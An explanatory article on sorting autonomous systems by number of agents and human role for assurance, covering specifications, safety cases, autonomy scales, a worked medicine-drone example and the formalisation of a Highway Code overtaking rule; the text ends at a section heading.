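# Classifying autonomous systems by number of agents and by human role for assurance

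## What are the four categories of autonomous system, and what is assurance?

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them with little or no human control. Driverless cars are the best-known kind. Others carry parcels by air, survey the seabed or help people to get dressed. One way to sort these systems is by whether they have one agent or several and whether people take part in the work. This gives four categories: a single agent, a group of agents, an agent that assists a person, and a group of agents that works with people.

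Assurance is all the planned work that gives justified confidence in a system, including testing, mathematical proof and any legally required formal approvals. The categories matter for assurance because a developer who adds more drones or a human partner to a single-drone delivery service has to make further promises about the service, some of which are much harder to check.

### The basic terms

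Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside supervision and control. Their example is a mobile robot. If a person steers it remotely the whole way, it is not autonomous. If a built-in control unit picks the moves, it is at least partly so, and there are cases in between, such as a robot that plans its own path to a goal someone else has chosen. (Several published scales grade these degrees.)

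*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, adds the condition that an autonomous system must work in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without help, but the paper calls it automated because the plant controls everything the robot can meet, so engineers can predict every decision it will make.

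An agent is a single robot, vehicle or program that senses, decides and acts by itself, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also describes agents as able to recognise when a person should take over. A vacuum cleaner has this ability in a small way if it stops and sends an alert when it gets stuck.

A specification is a definite statement of what a system must and must not do, and under which assumptions. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses the example of a lift to separate the machine, which engineers build, from the environment, which is already there. The building's owner requires the lift to come when someone presses the button. This requirement concerns floors, passengers and the lift car, none of which the control computer can act on directly. The computer can only switch a motor and read some sensors, so its specification mentions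 only those: set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait until the sensor at the floor turns on, switch the motor off.

What connects the specification to the owner's wish is a handful of facts about the lift shaft. In Jackson's example the sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. It therefore halts a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is good enough to walk out of. Jackson writes the general relation as

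E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. If E is true and the machine does what S demands, then R follows, and nobody needs any further fact about the world to draw the conclusion. Zave, who worked out this framework with Jackson, puts the emphasis more strongly: when it comes to requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

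If the brake wears and the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops, it halts 3.75 inches above the floor and people trip on their way out, even though the computer meets its specification. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. An engineer can test the control computer on a bench to verify that it cuts the motor when the sensor turns on, and it will pass. Validation is checking that the specification and the system meet the real need in the real setting. An engineer who rides the lift and measures the gap with a ruler will find that the lift fails validation.

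Jackson gives a case from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where in 1979 a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the electric current in the magnet that worked the valve, and nobody had specified that "shut" should refer to the position of the valve itself. The mistake contributed to the accident.

Engineers often cannot verify an autonomous system by testing the finished product. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A single car would have to drive non-stop for about 114 years to cover a million hours once. A large fleet would be faster, but it would put unverified cars on the road. Engineers therefore break the requirement into smaller ones for the sensors, brakes and control software, and check those by proof, simulation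 or testing. They often check a model of the system because the system itself is too complex.

A safety case gathers the results into an argument. Fisher and colleagues define an assurance case as an organised argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use with respect to stated concerns, and a safety case is an assurance case where the concern is safety. For the lift, one branch of the argument might claim that nobody can fall into the shaft, because a landing door stays locked unless the car is behind it, and cite the lock's test records so that a sceptic can see which evidence to challenge.

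Certification is an independent body's formal decision that a system meets the applicable rules. Developers of civil aircraft software, for example, mostly obtain certification from an aviation authority by showing compliance with a standard called DO-178C. Fisher and colleagues stress that the assessment is legal, not scientific. They also point out that current practice is often based on the assumptions that the possible hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them all in advance, and that the list will not change while the system is in use. These assumptions are reasonable for a lift, but much less so for a machine that learns during use or works among strangers.

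It is hard to establish how often developers of autonomous systems go through certification, partly because companies keep much of their work private. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports on an anonymous survey of 129 people that asked, among other things, whether their systems had gone through certification. The researchers collected the answers in 2019, some years before several guidelines and standards for developing and checking autonomous systems came out, so the answers are a poor guide to current practice. They are now repeating the survey.

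### Two questions, four categories

The four-way scheme comes from *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), which grew out of a workshop in a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. The final version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. The paper sorts application areas by whether they involve one agent or several, and by whether people interact with the system as part of it or as part of its environment. For each category, it gives example areas and describes what nobody yet knows how to specify well.

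| Category | Example areas | What is hard to specify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single agent | Automated driving; drones | Acceptable driving, in a form that a machine can read; the actions of other road users; what a drone should do in situations beyond its training |
| A group of agents | Robot swarms | Behaviour that emerges from the agents' interactions with each other and with their surroundings |
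| An agent that assists a person | Human–robot interaction; AI in healthcare | How a robot should perceive, reason and behave; how it should infer a person's state of mind as they interact; "black box" models, including the role of explanations and of pre-trained components |
| A group of agents that works with people | Emergencies; disaster relief | Collaboration between agents and different kinds of people; security when many parties collect, store and share large amounts of data |

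For driving, rules already exist, but they are not explicit enough for a computer. The British Highway Code, for example, tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, and a learner finds out from an instructor what that means in traffic.

An engineer can specify each robot in a swarm in the conventional way, but the swarm's performance depends on what the robots do together, which nobody programmed directly. In medical diagnosis, the experts never wrote down everything they look for in an image. A program can therefore score well by detecting an irrelevant detail that happens to correlate with the disease, and a specification that requires only accuracy will not rule this out. Emergencies add urgency and involve exceptions to everyday rules.

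Abeywickrama and colleagues chose these areas because members of their programme were working on them, and they do not offer the list as complete. Their question about people, whether humans interact with the system "as part of the system or the environment", is ambiguous. The reading that fits their examples counts a person as part of the system when he or she shares in the task. A patient whom a robot is helping into a coat is therefore part of the system, while a pedestrian crossing the road is part of a driverless car's environment. The question could also be read as asking whether people interact with the system at all. That reading would put driverless cars among the systems that involve people, because they interact with other drivers and pedestrians, but Abeywickrama and colleagues place driving under single agents.

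They credit the two criteria to Schneiders, Cheon and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Non-Dyadic Interaction* reviews research on interaction involving more than one person or more than one robot. Schneiders and colleagues checked all 587 full papers from the main conference on human–robot interaction between 2006 and 2020 and found 164 that studied such combinations. Of these, 85 involved one person with several devices, 39 involved several people with one robot, and 40 involved several of both. Such studies rose from 8 percent of the conference's papers in 2008 to 36 percent in 2020.

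The four categories are less closely based on the review by Schneiders and colleagues than the citation suggests. Schneiders and colleagues counted a robot with a separate tablet as "several devices" (but not a robot with a tablet fixed to its chest), so the 85 papers don't measure how many researchers were studying a person in charge of a robot team. They also excluded papers without human users, which removes lone agents and swarms, and they didn't ask whether a person is part of the system or of its environment. They did count the number of people, which the four categories leave out, so a robot with one patient is in the same category as a robot in a crowded museum.

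Counting is mainly what carried over, and it has the advantage that different people can apply it consistently. When a second reader independently sorted 25 of the papers, the two readers agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Abeywickrama and colleagues report no such check on their categories. Whether someone is part of the system is harder to judge than how many people are present, and two careful engineers might well disagree.

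### One medicine drone, four ways

An invented example shows what each category adds. A hospital wants to send antivenom to a clinic forty kilometres away and buys a drone.

At first the drone flies the route alone. A remote pilot would judge when the headwind had become too strong to go on. Now the drone has to make that judgment itself, so the developer needs a new safety claim: if the remaining charge will not cover the remaining distance, the drone lands at the nearest site on an approved list while it still has enough charge to get there. Checking this claim takes some work, but it involves only one drone, its battery and the weather.

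Then the hospital buys nineteen more drones. All twenty run the same software and satisfy the claim about landing. A storm crosses the valley while they are in the air. Each drone calculates that it cannot reach the clinic, and a dozen head for the same nearest site. No drone has malfunctioned, but the fleet needs a claim of its own, such as that no two drones ever come within fifty metres of each other in flight. Loss of separation between aircraft is a standard example of a hazard in Leveson and Thomas (2018), *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis. Twenty drones make 190 pairs, and the claim has to hold for every pair at every moment, so no test of one drone can establish it.

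In the next case there is again only one drone, and a medic is at the roadside with a farmer who has a snakebite. The medic guides the last part of the flight from a tablet, telling the drone where to land and when to wait. The developer no longer needs a claim about separation within the fleet, because no other delivery drone is in the air. The developer now needs a claim about control, which is that at every moment of the descent either the medic or the drone is in charge, and the medic knows which. If she believes she has told the drone to hold, but it has gone back to its own landing plan, she may walk under the rotors. The claim depends partly on the software and partly on what a tired person reads off a wet screen, which analysing the code will not settle.

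Finally, the whole fleet works in a flood with a rescue team of medics, boat crews and a coordinator. A medic sees that one casualty is getting worse and redirects a drone that was on its way to another. Somebody else was counting on that delivery, whereas at the roadside the person who redirected the drone was also the person waiting for it, so any harm would have been noticed. The team therefore needs a claim that whenever anyone redirects a drone, everyone who was relying on it finds out in time to arrange another. That claim can fail even if all the drones keep their distance and every medic knows who controls the drone in front of her.

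The rescue operation needs the fleet's claim about separation, the medic's claim about control, and the original claim about landing. The medic's drone doesn't need the separation claim, and the fleet on its own doesn't need the control claim, so the categories don't quite form a single sequence in which each adds to the claims of the one before.

### The line between the system and its environment

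The developer must show that everything inside the system behaves as required, but can rely on assumptions about what is outside it. When the lone drone reaches the clinic, a nurse comes out to collect the parcel, and at the roadside a medic does the same. The nurse is part of the environment, so the developer writes down an assumption, such as that nobody comes within five metres until the rotors stop, and argues that the drone is safe given that assumption. The medic is part of the system, so the developer has to show that medics with this tablet and this training do keep clear.

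Engineers formalise this as an assume-guarantee contract. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which applies the idea to software agents built on large language models, gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption A is that a separate policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may pay out. The guarantee G is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The agent must meet G only while A holds, so the contract permits any behaviour that satisfies G or violates A. If the policy service sends bad data, the agent cannot break the contract, whatever it pays out.

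A developer who cannot show that medics keep clear of the rotors may be tempted to reclassify the medic as part of the environment and assume that she keeps clear. That assumption lets the developer complete the proof, but the medic is in as much danger as before.

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst chooses, and they advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. At a nuclear plant, engineers cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearby city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. By that test the medic belongs inside the system, since the hospital trains her and the developer designs her tablet. Leveson and Thomas also warn analysts not to assume that human operators will perform as expected, so including a person in the system is a reason to study what she actually does.

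They also assume less about the environment than a contract does. They define a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, so a drone that drops its parcel from thirty metres is in a hazardous state even if the field below is empty. Considering the worst case is useful, but nobody can do it without limits. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose specification requires that it never hit a wall. Software that tries to construct a controller from that specification reports that none can exist, because the walls could move and hit the robot. An engineer has to add the assumption that walls cannot move, which a person would not think to write down. Every specification depends on assumptions like this one, and most of the disagreement is about which of them are reasonable.

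Developers of driverless cars record many of their assumptions about the environment in the operational design domain, the conditions the car is designed for, such as certain roads or times of day. A drone's domain might be daylight, wind below a stated speed and a list of surveyed routes. Leahy and colleagues argue that however well engineers document their assumptions, they cannot model aspects of the environment that they do not know about, so they ultimately rely on expectations about what could happen.

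Assumptions can also start out true and become false. Jackson insists that E must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and notes that human habits are notoriously hard to predict. The nurse may wait for the rotors to stop on the first fifty deliveries, then stop waiting because nothing has gone wrong. The drone would still meet its specification and the safety case would still look sound, but the assumption about the nurse would be false.

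*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on software agents that handle payments, shows the same gap. A record that a payment stayed within budget does not establish that the service charged no extra fees, because a proof connects a system to a model of it but does not show that the model matches the world. The paper's questions about a deployment's assumptions include who takes responsibility for them and what happens if they fail. For the five metres around the drone, the clinic might be responsible for a fence and a gate that stays locked while the rotors turn, and the developer for a sensor that stops the rotors if someone gets through. The sensor is part of the drone, so the developer has to show that it works.

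## How else can systems be sorted by number of agents and by human role?

The four categories put two drones in the same class as two thousand. They also don't distinguish a medic who steers a drone from one who only tells it where to go. Other schemes keep some of this detail, but most of their inventors wanted to design or compare robots, and few intended their schemes for certification.

### Groups of robots

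In 1996 Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy for Multi-Agent Robotics*, sorted groups of robots along seven axes.

| Axis | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Size | One robot; a pair; a limited number; effectively unlimited |
| Communication range | None; nearby robots only; any robot |
| Communication topology | Broadcast to all; messages to a named robot; links in a tree; links in a general network |
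| Communication bandwidth | Free; about as costly as moving; much more costly than moving; none |
| Reconfigurability | Fixed arrangement; coordinated rearrangement; any rearrangement |
| Processing ability of each robot | From a simple summing unit up to a general-purpose computer |
| Composition | Same hardware and software; same hardware; different hardware |

The value for size depends on the task as well as the number of agents. Dudek and colleagues give the example of searching for a lost robot in a closed area. An effectively unlimited supply of searchers can fill the area until one stands in every spot, so they are certain to find the lost robot without communicating. With a limited number, the same method succeeds only with some probability. An engineer therefore has to prove a guarantee in the first case and estimate a success rate in the second, although both systems are "a group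 of agents". For a lost child, Dudek and colleagues consider a probability of success inappropriate, so the searchers have to communicate.

The communication axes matter most when something breaks. If messages travel along a tree, losing one robot cuts off the robots on either side of it from each other, whereas a general network can have spare links. Suppose the hospital's twenty medicine drones keep apart by exchanging positions. If each drone broadcasts its own position, a failed transmitter hides only that drone, but if all positions pass through a lead drone, a failure of the lead's transmitter hides every drone from every other.

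Dudek and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately limit each robot's processing ability to that of a finite state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, because engineers can reason formally about something so simple. But a group of such robots need not be simple. They prove that an unlimited line of them, each able to read its neighbours' states, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

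In the proof, each robot stores one square of the Turing machine's tape and a copy of the machine's current state. Only one robot transmits at a time. It updates its own square, sends the new state outwards along the line, and passes the job of transmitting to its left or right neighbour, as the machine's read-write head would move. No general method can predict whether a Turing machine will ever stop, so none can predict whether this line of robots will, even if an engineer understands each robot completely. Real groups are finite, which rules out this extreme case, but an engineer still cannot infer that a group of simple robots is itself simple.

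Applying the axes takes some judgment. Dudek and colleagues write that bees can rearrange themselves quickly and cars on a highway cannot, yet they give both the same value for reconfigurability in their table of examples.

The seven axes record whether robots can exchange messages, but not what they achieve by doing so. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the example of a warehouse where identical robots must move packages to a loading zone. A small package takes one robot, a medium package takes two, and the large one takes three.

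If each robot picks a package at random, the robots are cooperating, which requires only that they share a goal and don't deliberately get in each other's way. Two of them may still go for the same box. If each robot announces which package it is going for and the others choose accordingly, they are coordinating. Coordinating moves the small packages faster, but the medium and large ones stay where they are. Moving those takes "capability complementarity", in which robots combine their abilities to do something none could do alone. This can happen by luck, if two robots reach a medium package at the same moment and start lifting. Karam and colleagues use "collaboration" only for robots that share the goal, exchange information and lift together, and so can clear the whole warehouse.

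The distinction affects what happens when a robot breaks down. If the robots only cooperate, the broken robot's package is delayed, but if three robots are carrying the large package together and one breaks, the other two cannot hold it. Karam and colleagues also ask who decides when robots should team up, which may be a central planner, the robots themselves or a leader for each team. A central planner is a single point of failure, so a safety case for that warehouse needs a claim about what the robots do when the planner stops responding.

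Cooperation is hard to test in this scheme because it depends on the robots' "intention", which Karam and colleagues acknowledge is an awkward notion for an engineered system. An inspector can log messages and joint lifts, but would have to ask the designers to learn the intention.

### Who commands whom

None of these definitions includes people. Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, use eleven features, most of which involve people, including how close the robot comes to them and whether a failure could kill someone. Another is the ratio of people to robots, which they write as an unreduced fraction. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that reducing it would make two people in charge of four robots look the same as one person in charge of two. Two people can cover for each other during breaks, but they can also send the same robot in different directions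 or each assume that the other is watching it.

The ratio does not show who gives orders to whom, so Yanco and Drury add eight patterns of command. The human side may be one person, a team that agrees on its orders, or several people who give orders independently. The robot side may be one robot, a team that divides the work among its members, or several robots that each follow their own orders. Yanco and Drury omit one of the nine possible combinations.

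| Pattern | Example | Who sorts out the work or any conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, one robot | A person directs a bomb-disposal robot | Nobody needs to |
| One person, robot team | A person tells robots to search a damaged building, and they divide up the rooms | The robots |
| One person, several robots | A person sends each robot to a different part of a chemical spill | The person |
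| Human team, one robot | A pilot and a sensor operator agree where to fly a drone | The people |
| Several people, one robot | One guest asks a waiter robot for canapés and another asks it for drinks | The robot |
| Human team, robot team | People agree on an area to watch, and a group of drones divides it up | The people, then the robots |
| Human team, several robots | Rescuers agree which robot will search which part of a building | The people |
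| Several people, robot team | People who have not consulted each other give orders to a group of factory robots | The robots |

If the robots resolve conflicts, the developer can test the software that does this or prove properties of it, but if people resolve them, the developer has to study the people. The four categories do not distinguish these cases, because they put the three patterns with one robot under "an agent that assists a person" and the other five under "a group of agents that works with people".

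The missing combination is several people giving independent orders to several independent robots. Yanco and Drury omit it because they believe that either the people or the robots must coordinate to some extent. That is reasonable for describing working systems, but a safety case also has to cover systems that have partly failed. If the factory robots in the last row lose the radio link between them, they are in the missing combination until the link comes back.

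Yanco and Drury also record the human role, using the five roles listed in Scholtz's *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (2003). Scholtz observed that robotics experts designed most human–robot interaction for other robotics experts, and wanted designers to consider what other people would need to know.

A supervisor tells the robot where to go and monitors it, while the robot plans its own route. An operator steers the robot or steps in to change its behaviour. A teammate does part of the same job, as when a worker assembles one part of a product and a robot assembles another. A mechanic or programmer changes the hardware or software. A bystander controls nothing but has to share the space, like someone who walks in on a robot vacuum cleaner. (The names were not yet stable. Two years earlier Yanco and Drury, in *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, had reported a shorter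 list from Scholtz in which the "mechanic" was the person driving the robot by remote control.)

The four categories treat the bystander as part of the environment and do not distinguish between the supervisor, operator and teammate. They also have no obvious place for the mechanic, although a hospital technician who installs a faulty update could invalidate the evidence for all twenty drones.

### Levels of autonomy

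The most familiar schemes grade how much a machine does by itself, regardless of the number of agents. Yanco and Drury measure the percentage of time that a robot carries out its task on its own. The remaining percentage is the time that a person must control it.

The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), based on who performs the driving task. A system that only warns the driver of a hazard is outside the scale because it doesn't change the driver's role. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is in use.

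In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher and colleagues adapt this scale to other machines and add a step, for a total of seven.

| Step | Nearest SAE level | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Everything |
| Low | No equivalent | Nothing, during straightforward tasks that the machine does alone |
| Assistance | 1 | Keeps some control, or stays ready to take it back at any time |
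| Partial | 2 | Watches the system and stays ready to intervene immediately |
| Conditional | 3 | May look away during certain tasks, but must intervene if the system asks |
| High | 4 | May leave the system alone in certain circumstances, such as within a certain area |
| Full | 5 | Nothing |

The added step puts the scale out of order. A machine with "low" autonomy needs nobody standing by, but a machine two steps higher needs someone watching it constantly. This is because "low" describes how easy the task is, while the higher steps describe how much attention the person must give.

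Small differences between neighbouring levels can also cause trouble. A level 3 car may signal its driver to take over, so the driver has to stay awake, whereas a level 4 car has to operate without the driver's help under its stated conditions. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between these two levels among the main changes in the 2021 edition. That edition also defines terms for remote support, in which a person helps the car from somewhere else.

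Fisher and colleagues distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope, which is the range of things that a system does autonomously. A vacuum cleaner that can cross a room, avoid obstacles and schedule its cleaning so as not to disturb anyone has greater scope than one that can only do the first two, even if neither needs help with what it does. Greater scope often makes a high level harder to reach, because a system that attempts more will meet more situations that it cannot handle alone. Designers therefore often narrow the scope. A shuttle that drives itself round one car park may have a higher level of autonomy than a car that drives itself across a country with someone watching the road.

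### The objection to levels

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that levels are a poor basis for designing teams of people and machines. They trace the idea to a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for underwater robots. At step 1 the person does everything, at step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The original table's title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems.

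One of their complaints is that a single number mixes two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do the job without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. A computer that can find the options, choose one and carry it out, but acts only when a person tells it to, is fully self-sufficient and not self-directed at all, yet it might score six on a ten-step scale. The same ambiguity may explain why Yanco and Drury call the Mars rover "largely autonomous", while Johnson and colleagues describe it as tightly controlled by NASA's engineers. The two groups may also have different rovers in mind, since Yanco and Drury first used the example in 2002, when only Sojourner had driven on Mars.

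A higher step does not always mean more power, either. A computer that lists options for a person ranks below one that makes the choice, but if it filters the list and the person cannot find out what it removed, it may already have made most of the choice.

Johnson and colleagues also point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Some of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the American military research agency DARPA, could follow a road but not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous in the competition, but would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road.

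As an alternative, Johnson and colleagues propose "coactive design", which starts from how people and machines depend on each other. For each step of a job, the designer lists what the person needs from the machine and what the machine needs from the person. Suppose the designer lets a computer go straight from finding options to choosing one, without waiting for a request. On a scale of levels, this counts as an increase in autonomy. The list also shows that the person no longer sees the options and can no longer direct the choice by deciding when it happens. Some entries, such as a message that the machine is running late, aren't needed to get the job done, but in the researchers' experience they separate great teams from good ones.

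Slides by IHMC (2017), the American institute where several of these researchers worked, list observability, predictability and directability as requirements for managing such dependencies. The medic at the roadside needs to see what the drone is doing, predict what it will do next, and make it do something else. A developer could test each of these requirements, whereas a level of autonomy does not specify them.

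Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, add evidence that researchers use "autonomy" to mean different things. They reviewed 500 papers on human–robot interaction that mentioned autonomy in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Of these, 238 used the term only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", and only 98 explicitly defined it. They cite one study in which more autonomy made people trust a robot more, and another in which it made them trust a robot less. They attribute the difference to how the studies measured autonomy, the first by how rarely a person intervened and the second by how sophisticated the robot's thinking was.

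Kim and colleagues also reject the assumption that the more a robot contributes, the less the person does. A remote-controlled robot needs a lot of operator input and makes no decisions itself. A drone swarm may need just as much operator input while the drones also do a great deal themselves. A scale that measures only human involvement gives both the same score, and percentages that must sum to 100 cannot describe the swarm.

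The best reply is that regulators need something simple. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the US Department of Transportation adopted the six SAE levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, which made them the de facto global standard. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of software agents that organisations build for themselves, cites the SAE levels as proof that such scales can be a basis for regulation where safety is critical. A regulator has to write rules before seeing most of the products, and manufacturers, courts and buyers all have to understand those rules, so a list of dependencies that changes with every task is no use to a regulator.

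Despite this reply, much of the objection still holds for designers, who were Johnson and colleagues' main audience and who learn little from a level about what to build. A regulator can accept that and still use levels to decide which rules apply to a car. Their point about small tasks is harder for a regulator to dismiss, because the manufacturer chooses the task. The car-park shuttle and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be at level 4, so a rule that refers to the level must also refer to the operating conditions.

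### Roles for the users of software agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for software agents by the role left for the user. It illustrates the levels with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it, and can take over any part. At level 3 she is a consultant. She cannot take over, but the agent asks her which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs permission, for instance at a login screen. At level 5 she is an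 observer, who can read an activity log and switch the agent off in an emergency.

The agent has the same model and tools at all five levels. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that a more capable agent need not be more autonomous. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has since adopted the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones.

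Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, to argue that the agent will behave at that level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could change when the agent asks for help and so invalidate the certificate, which the developer would then have to renew.

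A certificate could also support a safety case, for example by showing that an agent will consult its user before acting in a high-stakes situation. And it could help developers combine agents. A system of only level 1 agents would do nothing, because every agent would be waiting for orders. It could be hard to steer or audit a system of only level 5 agents.

The proposal has some gaps. Feng and colleagues count another program as a user if it makes the request, so a chatbot that passes a question to a medical agent is that agent's user. A certificate that the medical agent consults its user would not show that it ever consults a person. They also note that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the only difference between them is a user who clicks "approve".

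In the test that Feng and colleagues suggest, the tester first runs the agent without help, then with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it succeeds. Its autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to pass. But the amount of help an agent needs depends on its capability, which they want to keep separate from its autonomy. An error-prone agent that never asks before acting might need many corrections to pass. It would then be given a low level, although a low level is supposed to assure people that the agent will involve them.

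The same role name can refer to the human in one scale and the AI in another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, also covers an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI acts as "consultant" or "collaborator". Their consultant is an AI that a person calls on, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whom the AI calls on.

### One wheelchair under three schemes

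Wheelesley, a robotic wheelchair that Yanco described in a 2000 doctoral thesis, stayed in the middle of a path and avoided obstacles while its user told it which way to go. Yanco and Drury rate it as 75 percent autonomous. On the seven-step scale of Fisher and colleagues, it is best described as an assistance system, the third-lowest step, because the user controls where it goes.

Feng and colleagues designed their roles for software, but these can also be applied to the chair, which falls between two of them. The user does all the long-range planning, as an operator would, but the chair steers round a table without being asked, which a level 1 agent would not do.

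The 75 percent figure is puzzling. It is defined as a share of time, but the chair and its user work simultaneously, and Yanco and Drury report no timings. It looks more like an estimate of how much of the work the chair does.

The choice of scheme would affect where an accident investigation starts. Yanco and Drury's example of a critical failure is a robotic wheelchair that does not recognise a staircase going down. If Wheelesley fell down a staircase this way, an investigator who thought of it as 75 percent autonomous would probably start with the obstacle detection, while one who thought of it as an assistance system might start by asking why the user didn't stop it. Under the four categories, the chair is an agent that assists a person, which is correct but does not establish whose job it was to notice the stairs.

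Redfield (2021), in *A review of robotics taxonomies in terms of form and structure*, found robotics taxonomies in general to be "deeply fragmented in structure and form". The review covers schemes for teams, tasks, hand grasps, deception by robots and the causes of breakdowns. In some, a series of choices leads to a single category. Others give a robot a value on each of several axes, as Dudek and colleagues do, and some mix the two. The taxonomies were presented so inconsistently that Redfield had to use some judgment to redraw them in a common format.

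Redfield was concerned that researchers cannot reproduce each other's experiments unless they can state exactly how the experiments differed. A certifier has the same problem when a developer offers test results from one "collaborative" system as evidence about another. Before weighing the results, the certifier has to find out whether "collaborative" meant three robots carrying a box or a person editing a program's plan.

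## What must be specified and verified for a single agent?

A single agent is the simplest of the four categories to assure because the developer doesn't have to coordinate a fleet or study a human partner. Its specification is still hard to write, because much of what a car or robot should do exists only as advice to people, who fill in the gaps from experience.

### Turning "do not cut in" into a measurement

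Rule 163 of the Highway Code includes this instruction for returning to the left after overtaking: "as soon as you can but do not cut in". *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to turn such advice into checks that a computer can run on a record of a drive. An engineer rephrases one clause as a yes-or-no question that an outside observer could answer, then writes the question as a logical condition. Other engineers review the condition by hand, which is the only practical way to confirm that it means the same as the English. One rule can easily need five to ten checks, and the method does not work for some clauses. For example, Rule 163 also warns drivers not to assume that they can simply follow another car that is overtaking, and nobody can observe an assumption from outside the car.

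Harper and colleagues finished a check for another clause of the rule, which tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle in front before pulling out. For cutting in, they measured the distance involved but did not write the final condition. Writing it requires several choices that the Highway Code leaves to the driver.

One choice is whether the move back begins when the car starts to steer left or when its outline first touches the line between the lanes. The line is more practical because an observer can see it but can't see the steering wheel. Another choice is what to measure. Harper and colleagues use the distance between the two vehicles as the car begins to move back, which they call the cut-in clearance.

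The size of the gap is harder to settle. From the Highway Code's table of stopping distances, they derive the formula

stopping distance = 0.300v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²)

where v is the speed in miles per hour and the result is in metres. The first term is the distance that a car covers while its driver reacts, and the bracket is the distance that it covers while braking. At 50 mph these come to 15 and 37 metres. An engineer who wants the overtaken driver to be able to stop even if the car in front hits something and halts instantly will require 52 metres. An engineer who assumes that the car in front can only brake normally will require about 15, because both cars then cover at least some distance while braking and the overtaken driver mainly needs time to react.

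Neither version works for a parked car. At 0 mph the full formula gives a clearance of 6 centimetres and the reaction distance is zero, so the condition needs a minimum, such as 2 metres. The engineer must also decide whether the angle matters, since a car can leave plenty of room and still swerve back into its lane.

"As soon as you can" needs a number too. Without a deadline, a car could avoid cutting in by staying in the right-hand lane for ten miles. The engineer also has to decide what "can" means, because the car needs room ahead of it in the left lane as well as behind. With the 15-metre option, a minimum of 2 metres, a deadline of five seconds and no limit on the angle, the result is:

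- While any part of the car is crossing the line on its way back, the gap to the overtaken vehicle is at least 2 metres, and at least 0.3 metres for each mph of that vehicle's speed.
- Within five seconds of the moment when that gap exists and the left lane has room ahead, the car is wholly in the left lane.

A computer can check both conditions, but they are wrong in some situations. For example, an autonomous car facing an oncoming lorry should cut in even if the gap to a car doing 50 mph is only 12 metres.

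Language models can do some of the translation. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. Their prompt tells the model to list who is doing what, then describe the scene (including unstated facts, such as that the line separates opposing traffic), and then write the logic. The model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. It got 12 right with worked examples but without these steps, and 11 when the rules were in simplified, more regular English. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so a newer one would probably do better, but someone would still have to find the wrong translations.

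### Walls that might move

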